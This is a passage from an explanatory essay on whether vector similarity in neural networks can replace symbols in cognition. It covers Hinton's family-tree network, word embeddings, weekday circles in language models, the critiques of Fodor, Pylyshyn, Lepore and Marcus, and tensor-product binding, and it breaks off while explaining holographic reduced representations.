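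None of the six units encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. This is probably because the relationship alone determines the sex of the answer, since an aunt is always female, so the sex of the first person did not help. One of the six relationship units did encode the sex of the answer. The network had learned the features that helped with its task, which were not always the ones a person would list first.

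Hinton attributes the network's success to what he calls micro-inferences. For example, a husband and wife in these trees belong to the same generation, so a unit that becomes active when the first person is old and the relationship is "husband" can help activate old people as answers. This unit is useful for many facts, including facts absent from the network's training data. If the network learns enough about a newcomer called Jane to represent her as old, it will predict that her husband is old too.

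Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had held back. He trained it twice, from different random starting weights, and it got all four right in one run and three in the other. Seven correct answers out of eight is encouraging, but the test was very small. It was also harder than it looks, because the first person in each question had appeared in training with other people but never with the correct answer. A network that only linked people who had appeared together would have done badly. The network also tended to slightly activate the answer's counterpart in the other family, as we would expect if it was using the analogy between the trees.

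Hinton wrote that backpropagation was quite unlike anything known to occur in the brain, and presented it to show what gradually adjusting weights can achieve. Paccanaro and Hinton later reported, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, better generalisation on a family-relationships task than any earlier published method.

According to *Lecture 4b*, Bochman's (2017) notes on Hinton's online course, Hinton concluded from the family trees that two theories of concepts need not be rivals. In the first, a concept is a set of features, which explains why some concepts are similar. In the second, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which suits a graph of nodes and links. Hinton's reason is that a network can use vectors of features to implement a graph of relations. The family-tree network was given only relations, and it learned features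 that allowed it to infer further relations.

### How text makes the day vectors similar

The weekday example requires embeddings for ordinary words, which networks learn from a similar task on a much larger scale. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) trained a network to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. The network learned the embeddings and the predictions together.

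The standard method at the time relied on counts of short word sequences, typically three words long. Most long sequences never occur twice, so these models had to estimate the probability of a new sentence from short overlapping fragments. They also ignored similarity between words. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* illustrates the problem with the sentence "The cat is walking in the bedroom". A model trained on this sentence should give "A dog was running in a room" almost the same probability. If corresponding words such as "cat" and "dog" or "walking" and "running" have similar vectors, the second sentence gets a similar probability because small changes in the vectors produce only small changes in the prediction.

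The model learns something about a huge number of sentences from a single training sentence. In "The cat is walking in the bedroom", six words could each be swapped for one of these neighbours, which gives 2⁶ = 64 sentences, counting the original. If each of those six positions had ten suitable words, there would be a million. In the first version of the paper, from 2000, Bengio et al. reported that the network did much better than a leading three-word model on two collections of text.

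None of this explains why "Tuesday" and "Thursday" should end up with similar vectors in the first place. The reason is easiest to see in a simpler method called skip-gram, which uses each word's vector to predict the words near it. It scores a possible neighbour by taking the dot product of the word's vector with a vector for that neighbour, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of neighbour c near word w = exp(c·w) / (sum of exp(c′·w) over all possible neighbours c′).

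According to the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing 1*, the vectors usually start out random, and training adjusts them while moving through the text. Each step makes a word's vector more like the vectors of the words that occur near it there.

Suppose there are only three possible neighbours, with fixed vectors: "meeting" = (1, 0), "morning" = (0, 1) and "handle" = (−1, −1). The table gives invented figures for how often each neighbour occurs near three words, and the vector for each word that reproduces its figures exactly.

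| Word | Near "meeting" | Near "morning" | Near "handle" | Best vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 60% | 30% | 10% | (0.83, 0.14) |
| Thursday | 55% | 35% | 10% | (0.72, 0.27) |
| Cup | 5% | 25% | 70% | (−1.42, 0.19) |

The vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are about 0.17 apart, while those for Tuesday and "cup" are about 2.2 apart. The best vector for a word depends only on its neighbouring words and how often each occurs, so words with nearly the same neighbours get nearly the same vector. In real training, the neighbours' vectors also change, there are many thousands of words, and each vector has perhaps hundreds of numbers, but training still pushes words with similar neighbours towards similar vectors. People write about meetings on both Tuesday and Thursday, and a network that has to predict both kinds of sentence does better if it represents the two days alike.

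Differences between vectors can also carry information. In a 2008 email that he later posted online, Hinton described word vectors of 100 numbers, trained so that the vectors for the preceding words would predict the vector for the next one. His group could not interpret the individual numbers, but he wrote that the vectors could complete analogies "in a very dumb way". To find the word that is to "are" as "was" is to "is", a program subtracts the vector for "is" from the vector for "was", adds the result to the vector for "are", and looks for the closest word other than those three. This procedure found "were". Someone had to specify the subtraction, but no one gave the program a rule about tenses.

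### Analogy first, logic later

Bengio, LeCun and Hinton say that the ease with which vectors support analogy suggests that "immediate, intuitive analogical reasoning is our primary mode of reasoning", and that step-by-step logical reasoning developed much later. This is a much stronger claim than that similar concepts are treated alike. It implies that the Classical view is wrong to model thinking on something close to logical inference, because the mind works mostly by similarity.

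They had already contrasted symbols with vectors in a 2015 *Nature* review of deep learning. The review described an instance of a symbol as something whose only property is that it is identical or not identical to other instances. To reason with symbols, we have to bind them to variables in carefully chosen rules. Networks instead use large vectors and tables of weights to make the quick, intuitive inferences that underlie common sense.

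Hinton was still making this point in 2023, when he said in the On the Media interview *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that the only property of a symbol is that one can tell whether two symbols are the same or different. He said that a word is a pointer to a large vector of activity, and that people think with the vectors and use words to share their thoughts. He was replying to Noam Chomsky's view that thought is very close to language, though the language of thought hypothesis does not require anyone to think in English. He also described a person as a "huge analogy machine" and said that people are pretty bad at explicit reasoning. He has since given a more elaborate account of how words combine. According to the blog post *Attending a lecture* (2026), he described a word in an April 2026 lecture as having thousands of trailing hands and gloves that let it connect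 with other words in specific ways.

Hinton's ChatGPT example from the same interview shows what he means by intuitive thinking. Someone asked the chatbot to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. It wrote that all socks are endowed with certain inalienable rights by their manufacturer, where the Declaration speaks of a creator. Hinton explains this by saying that the system had suitable vectors for socks, manufacturers, God and creation, so it could find the counterpart of God in the world of socks. This analogy is more impressive than the one between Tuesday and Thursday, because a manufacturer and God are not very similar in themselves but have the same relation to what they made.

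Networks' skill at analogy is only weak evidence about people, since the inference assumes that brains represent concepts in much the same way. Bochman's notes on Hinton's course contain a better argument. Even someone following explicit rules has to see which rule to apply. If choosing a rule always required another rule, choosing that one would require a third, and the reasoning could never start. At some point a thinker has to recognise what kind of situation it is in without further steps, and matching patterns by similarity is a plausible way to do so. This would make intuitive recognition necessary for explicit reasoning, which supports the claim that recognition is more basic, but it would not show that recognition can replace the rules.

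Near the end of *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton observe that people can correctly interpret new combinations of familiar concepts, even very unlikely ones, as long as the combinations follow patterns of syntax and meaning that they already know. They ask how to design networks with this ability. They think twentieth-century symbolic AI had the right aims for deliberate reasoning, which include dividing knowledge into pieces that are easy to recombine and manipulating "abstract variables, types, and instances". They want networks that can do all of this while still working with vectors. So while they argue for the value of similarity, they accept that a mind also needs something like the abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn had built their theory around.

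## What similarity leaves out, and how its defenders answer

Similar vectors explain how a lesson about Tuesday can carry over to Thursday, but by themselves they do not explain how people combine "Tuesday" with other concepts, tell the two days apart, or handle a word in a position where they have never encountered it. Critics had raised most of these points long before Bengio, LeCun and Hinton published the weekday example in 2021, so their objections apply to this type of argument rather than to that example in particular.

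### Features and sentence structure

A connectionist can accept that "has a handle" is not part of the symbol CUP and still hope to build sentences out of features. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider one way of doing this, which they find in Hinton's work. Each feature stands for a person in a role, so the belief that John loves Mary becomes the set

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}.

Each item in the set, such as John-agent, is a single feature with no meaningful parts, and the hyphen is only part of its label. The proposal treats subsets as constituents, but {John-agent, Mary-patient} is a subset, and "John loves Mary" has no constituent made up of just John and Mary.

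A worse problem appears when someone believes two things of this kind at once. The belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally becomes

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}.

The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary produces the same set, and so does the belief that John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally. The feature Mary-patient records that someone does something to Mary, but not whether they love or hate her. Measuring similarity can't distinguish these beliefs, because the distance between identical sets is zero.

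More specific features, such as one for John as the agent of loving Mary, would separate these beliefs, but a mind would need a very large number of them. With 100 names and 50 verbs, the simple scheme needs 100 agent features, 100 patient features and 50 verb features, or 250 in total. A scheme with a feature for every combination of agent, verb and patient needs 500,000. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this a "grotesque explosion of primitives". They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

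Even the larger scheme does not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary" unless it adds features to mark the difference. It also leaves systematicity unexplained. John-agent and John-patient share only the "John" in their labels, so a mind could have one and lack the other.

A defender of distributed representations could give John-agent and John-patient similar, overlapping patterns. This would restore a connection between the two features, but it would not stop the beliefs from blending. If a network adds up the patterns for the six features above, all three beliefs produce the same total. The features could instead have a syntax of their own, but Fodor and Pylyshyn regard that as accepting the Classical view, and in 1988 they knew of no other solution. Connectionists soon proposed operations that bind each filler to its role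 inside a vector. Those operations add something to similarity, so the objection to similarity alone succeeds on this point.

### The right distance and the same relation

Smolensky had pointed out that vectors, unlike symbols, lie in a space in which some are close together and others far apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply in a footnote that practically any theory of cognition implies distances between mental representations. In a Classical theory, the distance between two representations might depend on how many computational steps it takes to derive one from the other. Providing a distance therefore doesn't count in a theory's favor unless experiments confirm that it is the right one.

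In another footnote they add that the connectionist account of generalisation is old. Empiricist philosophers had also explained generalisation by shared features, and critics had attacked the idea for centuries. Hinton and colleagues' treatment of apes, in which the shared part of several patterns represents the type, belongs to this tradition, as does a feature analysis of word meanings that Fodor himself published with Jerrold Katz in 1963.

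Defenders have a fairly good answer to the demand for the right distance. In a network, the distance between two vectors affects how far learning spreads from one to the other, so a theory that specifies the vectors also predicts which mistakes and successful guesses a learner will make. Theorists also don't have to choose the distances by hand. The family-tree network learned from 100 facts to represent a person's generation and branch of the family. This shows that training can find a useful distance, but a theorist would still need evidence that people use the same one.

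Some inferences need something that no distance provides. Fodor and Pylyshyn give this example:

- Turtles are slower than rabbits.
- Rabbits are slower than Ferraris.
- So turtles are slower than Ferraris.

The inference works because "slower than" stands for the same relation in both premises and that relation is transitive. If the phrase's meanings in the two premises had only a family resemblance, as Smolensky suggested, it would be hard to see why the conclusion follows. It isn't enough that both relations are transitive. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris.

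The difficulty grows with the length of the argument. If A is identical to B and B is identical to C, then A is identical to C, and the same holds for a chain of any length. But small distances add up, so if each use of a word is within 0.1 of the next, the first and the eleventh could be 1.0 apart.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object to any theory that replaces sameness of meaning with similarity of meaning. They argue that things that are only similar are always similar in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Likewise, someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation, even though its manufacturer made sure it was similar to a diamond.

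Defenders of networks can reply that networks have sameness too, since each occurrence of the word "slower" in a transformer starts with the same embedding. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, uses this fact against his opponents. He writes in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that embeddings "look remarkably like symbols", because each word often has its own vector, much as each letter has its own binary number in ASCII, a standard computer code.

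The other words in the sentence then change the vector, so the inference about turtles depends on whether later layers preserve something the same in both premises. A network could learn to do this, but the inference would then rely on what stays the same, and the closeness of the vectors would not explain it.

### Telling the days apart

Animals and people often need to respond very differently to similar things. Fodor and Lepore point out that a landscape with a hungry tiger can look much like a landscape without one. The weekday example raises a milder form of the same problem. Wednesday follows Tuesday and Friday follows Thursday, so a network that gave nearly the same answer for Tuesday and Thursday would often be wrong.

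In the three-number example, the days differ only in the third number, which is 0.1 for Tuesday and 0.3 for Thursday. A unit that has to output 0 for Tuesday and 1 for Thursday therefore needs a weight of 5 on that number. With weights of (0, 0, 5) and a bias of −0.5, the outputs are:

- Tuesday: 0.5 − 0.5 = 0
- Thursday: 1.5 − 0.5 = 1

The unit works, but it also magnifies errors. If noise changes the third number by 0.05, the output changes by 0.25. The closer two vectors are, the more easily what a network learns about one carries over to the other, and the harder it is for the network to treat them differently.

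Defenders can answer that a vector can represent both how things are alike and how they differ, in separate dimensions. Suppose two of the dimensions place the seven days in order around a circle, each about 51.4 degrees from the next. Moving two days forward is then a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day. The vectors would represent the order of the week as well as the similarity between its days.

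Language models do contain circles like this. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the days of the week lie in order around a circle in the activity vectors of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The team found these circles using a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks each activity vector into a few directions from a large set.

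They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of starting day and number from one to seven. Of the 49 prompts, Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 answered 8, about as many as guessing would get right, even though it had the circle.

To find out whether the two better models used their circles, Engels and colleagues changed the vector at the word for the starting day. They moved its position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the vector with an average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt about the other day, so these models did use the circle to identify the starting day. Tests in Mistral with points inside and outside the circle suggested that the angle encoded the day.

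The circle does not explain why Tuesday and Thursday are alike. We can measure likeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. The table gives the cosines for seven vectors evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and then for the same vectors after adding an identical part of length 3 to each in other dimensions. Adding this shared part changes a cosine of c to (9 + c) ÷ 10.

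| Pair of days | Steps apart | Circle only | Circle plus shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Tuesday and Thursday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.88 |
| Tuesday and Friday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.81 |

On the circle alone, Tuesday and Thursday are less alike than two perpendicular vectors, so the similarity that Bengio, LeCun and Hinton rely on must lie in other dimensions, where all the days are similar. The network can use those shared dimensions to apply what it learns about one weekday to the others, and use the circle to tell the days apart. This seems to me the best reply to the objection, but it also shows that "close together" is too simple a description of how the vectors represent the days.

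The circle itself probably comes from ordinary regularities in text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked this out mainly for the months. They observed that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mostly on how many months separate them. In a table of these frequencies, each row is then the same as the row above, shifted along by one place. The main patterns in such a table are always sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves gives item number j out of n the position

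( cos(2πj/n), sin(2πj/n) ),

and these positions form a circle. Simple embedding methods learn the main patterns in the table, so they learn the circle too, and the predicted shapes closely matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the vectors inside a large language model.

Karkada and colleagues subtract the average of the months' embeddings before plotting them, which removes whatever all the months share. The months still formed a circle when they deleted every sentence that contained two months, because many other words also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other kinds of symmetry and shows how embeddings of musical chords can form the circle of fifths.

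A model may represent the months in a circle without using the circle to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than turning the vector for August half-way round the circle.

Their evidence comes from copying part of the model's activity from one question to another. Copying the relevant part from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", and copying in the other direction tended to make it output 14. The same 28 units in one layer helped to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The circle was present at the word for the starting month or day, but not at the point where the model combined that month or day with the number.

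These results fit with the earlier experiments, since the model can use the circle to identify the starting day without using it to do the sum. But they make it harder to argue that similarity explains the whole performance, because an adding procedure that works the same way for weekdays, months and hours looks more like a general rule than an analogy between neighbours. The rule is still imperfect, and most of the model's errors on offsets within a single cycle came from questions whose answer wraps round to the start.

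The positions between the days on the circle may not mean anything, either. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the vector slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shift it about as much. Moving a vector half-way to the next day changed the time that Llama-3.1-8B predicted for a train by about a minute at most. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

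When Gupta and colleagues moved vectors steadily round the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day of the week and rapidly in between. They concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring. They also found that the preceding words mostly shift all seven day vectors together and leave their arrangement intact.

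Discrete states that keep their relations to one another in different contexts have something in common with symbols, although the positions of the weekday states also encode an order. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven of them. A concept such as colour might behave differently.

### Words from outside the category

Similarity helps most with new members of a familiar category. In an example from *Constituent similarity and systematicity* (Phillips, 2000), someone hears that John painted the chair red and infers that the colour of the chair is red. A network that has already learned similar vectors for the colours can learn this inference from a few of them and extend it to the rest. Phillips asks what happens with words that don't belong to such a category.

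Suppose that John painted the chair mango. People can say what colour the chair is even if they have only met "mango" as the name of a fruit. If the vector for "mango" uses different units from the vectors for colours, training on colours has not adjusted the weights that "mango" needs. Someone might reply that fruits and colours both belong to a wider category of things with names, so Phillips changes the example to "John painted the chair aka". English speakers can answer that the chair is aka without knowing that "aka" is Japanese for red. They have no earlier experience of the word that could have given it a vector like those of the colours.

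Marcus set a similar test in 1998. As Phillips describes it, the test requires a network to handle items that are absent from its training examples, and Marcus showed that two standard kinds of network fail it when each word has its own unit. Training changes a weight only when activity arrives through it, so if the unit for "aka" is inactive throughout training, the weights from that unit keep their random starting values. Distributed vectors reduce the problem, because a new word can use units whose weights were trained on other words. But the weights from any feature that stays at zero throughout training are still untrained, so the network has no basis for using that feature later.

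Mikael Bodén and Lars Niklasson proposed that context could supply the missing likeness. They trained a network on the facts that Ernie, a bird, can fly and that Bo, a fish, cannot, and then introduced a new name in the sentence "Jack can fly". Correcting the network's error on this sentence changed the vector for Jack until it resembled Ernie's. Phillips accepts that a method of this kind might work for "aka", but he points out that Jack's vector was random at first. The likeness therefore resulted from the context and could not have been what allowed the network to interpret that context.

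Attention offers a more direct reply. Suppose the query at the point where the answer belongs matches the key of whatever word comes after "painted the chair". The network can then copy that word into its answer using the same weights, whether the word is "red", "mango" or "aka". Training may not produce this arrangement, and the arrangement may not work for vectors very unlike those in training. When it does work, it answers the objection by relying on the word's place in the sentence rather than on similarity.

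Phillips gives a harder case, transverse patterning, which resembles rock, paper, scissors. In each set of three items, A predicts B, B predicts C and C predicts A. If the items are a triangle, a square and a circle, someone who understands the pattern and learns that the triangle predicts the square can work out that the square predicts the circle. A network that relied on similarity might instead choose a pentagon, because it has one more side than a square, as a square has one more than a triangle. The right answer depends on the third item, but the distance between the triangle and the square is the same whatever that item is.

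The evidence that people can do this is indirect. Phillips infers it from an experiment in which people mastered a more complicated pattern and applied it perfectly by the fourth set of items. If that inference is right, likeness between pairs of items can't be the whole explanation. A network with attention could process all three items at once, but it would again need to represent how they are related.

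Marcus has applied the same line of criticism to deep learning. In Nautilus he writes that symbols allow procedures to apply "independently of any similarity to known examples", which is almost the reverse of the advantage that Bengio, LeCun and Hinton claim for vectors. A word processor, for example, can copy a passage whether or not it resembles any earlier one. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a reply to an essay by LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, Marcus traces the remaining problems of neural networks to situations that differ from their training, and credits Fodor and Pylyshyn with first emphasising them. He quotes the 2015 call by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton for "operations on large vectors" in place of rules for symbols, but does not discuss the weekday example.

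LeCun and Browning had written that everyone working in deep learning agrees that human-like AI needs symbolic manipulation, which they thought a system could learn. Marcus regards the first claim as a major concession and accepts that the second might be true, so neither side was still claiming that similarity is enough. He thinks, though, that people may be born with the ability. He cites experiments from his laboratory in which infants extended abstract patterns beyond the examples they had heard. These experiments are better evidence about minds than the failures he cites in particular AI systems, such as a 2022 model's trouble with multiplying four-digit numbers, because later systems can overcome such failures.

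### Comparing vectors across minds

The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a more ambitious version of the vector theory, in which a concept's position in a space of features gives its meaning. In his example, each dimension of the space measures a property of a face, such as the width of the nose, and people should judge two faces to be similar when their positions are close. Fodor and Lepore object that whether this holds depends on the choice of dimensions. If one dimension measured the person's weight, distances in the space would no longer predict which faces look alike.

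Two people's spaces may also have different dimensions. Suppose one person believes that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension for distance from Guadalajara that the second person's lacks. Fodor and Lepore say that the theory does not determine how similar the two people's concepts of Nebraska are, because it defines distance only within a single space. Comparing only the shared dimensions does not solve the problem, because it can leave out differences between the concepts. Two people might agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one also thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles.

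Churchland answered that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had found a way to compare networks with different connections, different inputs and different numbers of units. We can see how such a comparison is possible by looking at distances within each network instead of at the individual numbers. The values here are invented:

| Concept | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | (1, 1) | (0, 3, 0) |
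| Thursday | (2, 1) | (0, 3, 2) |
| Onion | (1, 5) | (8, 3, 0) |

In network A, Tuesday is 1 away from Thursday and 4 away from onion, and Thursday is about 4.12 away from onion. In network B, the corresponding distances are 2, 8 and about 8.25. Each distance in B is twice the one in A, so the two networks arrange the three concepts in the same way, even though one uses two units and the other uses three.

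Fodor and Lepore reply that this compares the wrong things. The dimensions of such a space correspond to neurons, but the dimensions in Churchland's theory of meaning correspond to properties such as the width of a nose. Finding that two people's brains are in similar states does not show that the people are having similar thoughts, unless someone also explains why the two kinds of similarity go together.

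The circle of weekdays supports part of their reply. If we match each day in one evenly spaced circle with the following day in another, all the distances still agree, so distances among the seven days can't show which vector stands for Tuesday. A researcher can find out by giving both networks the word "Tuesday" or by comparing the days with many other concepts. The first method relies on a link between the vector and something outside the network. Churchland also seems to need such a link to explain what his dimensions mean. Fodor and Lepore ask why the same kind of link could not give the concept of a dog its meaning without relying on its position.

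This objection favours symbols over vectors less than it might seem to. Fodor and Lepore admit that theories based on sameness of meaning face similar problems, including how two people with different beliefs can share a concept. And unlike Churchland's theory, the weekday argument needs only distances inside one network, because what someone learns about Tuesday can carry over to Thursday even if nobody can compare that person's vectors with anyone else's.

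## Binding words to roles inside a vector: tensor products

The distance between two vectors reflects who loves whom only if the vectors already record it. Paul Smolensky proposed the best-known way of recording it in a 1987 technical report, where he multiplied the vector for each word by a vector for its role. This was a stronger answer than his 1988 argument that distributed patterns already have approximate constituents, which he illustrated with a cup of coffee.

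### A cup with coffee, minus the cup

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument works only against networks that give each concept its own unit. In a distributed network, he held, one part of the pattern for a complex idea belongs to one of its ingredients and another part to another. To find these parts he borrowed a procedure from Pylyshyn himself, who had suggested it in a debate at a 1984 conference. One takes the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracts the pattern for a cup without coffee. Smolensky used deliberately crude microfeatures:

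| Microfeature | Cup with coffee | Cup without coffee | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container with a handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid with curved sides and bottom | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column represents coffee only as it is in a cup. The liquid has curved sides because the cup does, and touching porcelain depends as much on the cup as on the coffee. Starting from a can with coffee, or a tree with coffee, would leave a different pattern.

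Smolensky accepted this and thought it marked a real difference between networks and symbol systems. In a symbolic expression, the context of "coffee" is the symbols around it, whereas in a network the context changes the coffee pattern itself. The patterns for coffee in a cup, a can and a tree have a family resemblance, and he argued that the network treats them similarly because of their common features. This similarity would then serve most of the purposes served in a Classical system by a symbol being identical in every context.

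Lormand doubts that anything in the example represents coffee. The pattern in the last column seems to mean a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell that is touching porcelain, and it would not respond to coffee beans or dried granules. To treat the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff, the system would need something else to group them, and Lormand asks why that would not be a context-independent symbol for coffee. This criticism of the example seems right, because the patterns for the liquid and the beans might share hardly any active features. Adding features could create an overlap, but an overlap that was the same in every context would be much like the symbol that Smolensky wanted to do without.

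Subtraction also ignores the relation between the ingredients. It works acceptably for coffee because one of the microfeatures happens to represent the liquid touching the cup. But "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, so a network that just adds up their patterns gets the same total for both. Smolensky acknowledged that many difficult problems remained in representing complex structures.

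### Multiplying fillers by roles

A role is a position in a structure, such as agent or patient, and a filler is the item that occupies it, such as John or Mary. In Smolensky's scheme every role and every filler has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector. This gives a table of products, or matrix, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. Mathematicians call it the tensor product and write it f ⊗ r. The vector for the whole structure is the sum of these tables:

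S = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + … + fₙrₙᵀ

The small T stands for "transposed", so the role vector is written as a row and the filler as a column.

Let John = (1, 2), Mary = (2, 1), agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). Binding John to agent gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and binding Mary to patient gives one with rows (0, 2) and (0, 1). Adding the two matrices entry by entry gives the code for "John loves Mary".

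| Sentence | Adding the word vectors | Adding the tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (3, 3) | rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (3, 3) | rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) |

The matrix is still an activity vector, since a network can hold its four numbers in four units. The example leaves out "loves", which needs its own role. *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture* (Guarini, 1996) includes it by using three roles, for subject, verb and object, and adding the three tensor products together.

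This improves on the feature sets that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, because a single operation produces both John as agent and John as patient from the vector for John. With 153 vectors (for 100 names, 50 verbs and the three roles) and one way of multiplying them, a network can form all 500,000 name-verb-name sentences.

The codes also keep the advantage that Bengio, LeCun and Hinton claim for vectors. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, gives the rule for the dot product of two bindings:

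(f₁ ⊗ r₁) · (f₂ ⊗ r₂) = (f₁ · f₂) × (r₁ · r₂).

If Tuesday and Thursday occupy the same role, the cosine similarity of their bindings equals that of the two words. But the dot product of agent and patient in the example is zero, so John as agent and John as patient have zero similarity, and what a network learns about one by adjusting its weights does not carry over to the other. Overlapping roles would let some of that learning carry over, but they make the words harder to recover.

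### Getting the words back

To find out who the agent is, the network multiplies the matrix by the agent vector. That means taking the dot product of each row with (1, 0). For "John loves Mary" the rows are (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the answers are 1 and 2, which make up the vector for John. Multiplying by the patient vector (0, 1) gives 2 and 1, which is Mary. This step is called unbinding, and it works because

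S × agent = John × (agent · agent) + Mary × (patient · agent) = John × 1 + Mary × 0.

The second term vanishes only because the role vectors are at right angles. If agent were (1, 0) and patient were (1, 1), the code for "John loves Mary" would have rows (3, 2) and (3, 1). Multiplying it by the agent vector would then give (3, 3), the sum of the vectors for John and Mary.

Multiplying by (1, −1) still recovers John exactly, because 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2. This works because the dot product of (1, −1) with agent is 1 and with patient is 0. Every role has a vector like this as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, which means that no role vector is a sum of multiples of the others. If patient were (2, 0), twice the agent vector, nothing could separate the two people. Role vectors with two numbers therefore allow at most two roles.

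Smolensky requires the filler vectors to be linearly independent as well, so that the network can also find the role of a given filler, such as John. Guarini describes a network that can find fillers from roles and roles from fillers. One group of units holds a filler, another holds a role, and a third group, the binding units, stores their products, adding each new product to those already stored. Given the vector for Jack while the binding units hold "Jack loves Jill", the network produces the vector for the subject role. Its junctions have to multiply two activities, which the simple units of most networks in the 1980s did not do.

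### Sentences inside sentences

Fodor and Pylyshyn's harder example was someone who believes both that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally. Adding the tensor products for the two beliefs does not keep them separate, because the agent role then holds the sum of John and Bill, the verb role the sum of "loves" and "hates", and the patient role the sum of Mary and Sally. The beliefs that John loves Sally and that Bill hates Mary give the same total.

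Treating a whole sentence as a filler solves this problem. If S₁ is the code for "John loves Mary" and S₂ the code for "Bill hates Sally", then S₁ ⊗ first + S₂ ⊗ second keeps the two beliefs separate. The network can unbind the first belief and then unbind its agent. The code for "John loves Mary" can also fill the patient role in "Sue knows that John loves Mary".

Smolensky's general version uses trees in which every branching point has a left and a right branch. If p is the code for everything on the left and q the code for everything on the right, the code for the whole tree is

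s = p ⊗ left + q ⊗ right.

Since p and q may themselves be trees, the formula applies again inside each of them. For a tree with John on the left and "loves Mary" on the right, it gives

John ⊗ left + loves ⊗ left ⊗ right + Mary ⊗ right ⊗ right.

Each word now comes with a record of its position. "Loves" is on the left branch of the right branch.

Tensor products can become very large, because every further level of nesting multiplies the number of units. If word vectors have 100 numbers and there are three roles, a simple sentence needs 300 units, a sentence inside it needs another 900, and a sentence inside that needs another 2,700. Five levels take 36,300 units and ten take nearly nine million. Trees of unlimited depth would need infinitely many, so a real network can only represent trees up to a certain depth.

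Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that giving a network more memory turns it into a different machine. Smolensky's mathematics partly answers this objection. He proves that, for a large class of operations on trees, the weights consist of one finite table repeated, so a network for deeper trees needs more copies of the table but no new kind of connection. This makes the network more like a Turing machine with extra tape, although a person or a process of growth still has to supply the copies.

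### Codes that stay the same size

Tony Plate, then a student of Hinton's in Toronto, found a way to stop the growth. In his holographic reduced representations, which he introduced in 1991, binding two vectors of a given length produces a third vector of the same length. The operation is circular convolution. For vectors a and b with n numbers each, counted from zero, number k of the result is

cₖ = a₀bₖ + a₁bₖ₋₁ + … + aₙ₋₁bₖ₋ₙ₊₁,

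where a negative position wraps round to the end of the vector. In effect, the network computes the full table of products and then adds it up along its diagonals.

If John is (1, 2, 0) and agent is (1, 0, 1), adding their nine products along the wrapped diagonals gives (3, 2, 1). To recover John, we convolve this result with (1, 1, 0), which is the agent vector with its first number kept and the rest reversed. This gives (4, 5, 3), which is John plus an unwanted (3, 3, 3).

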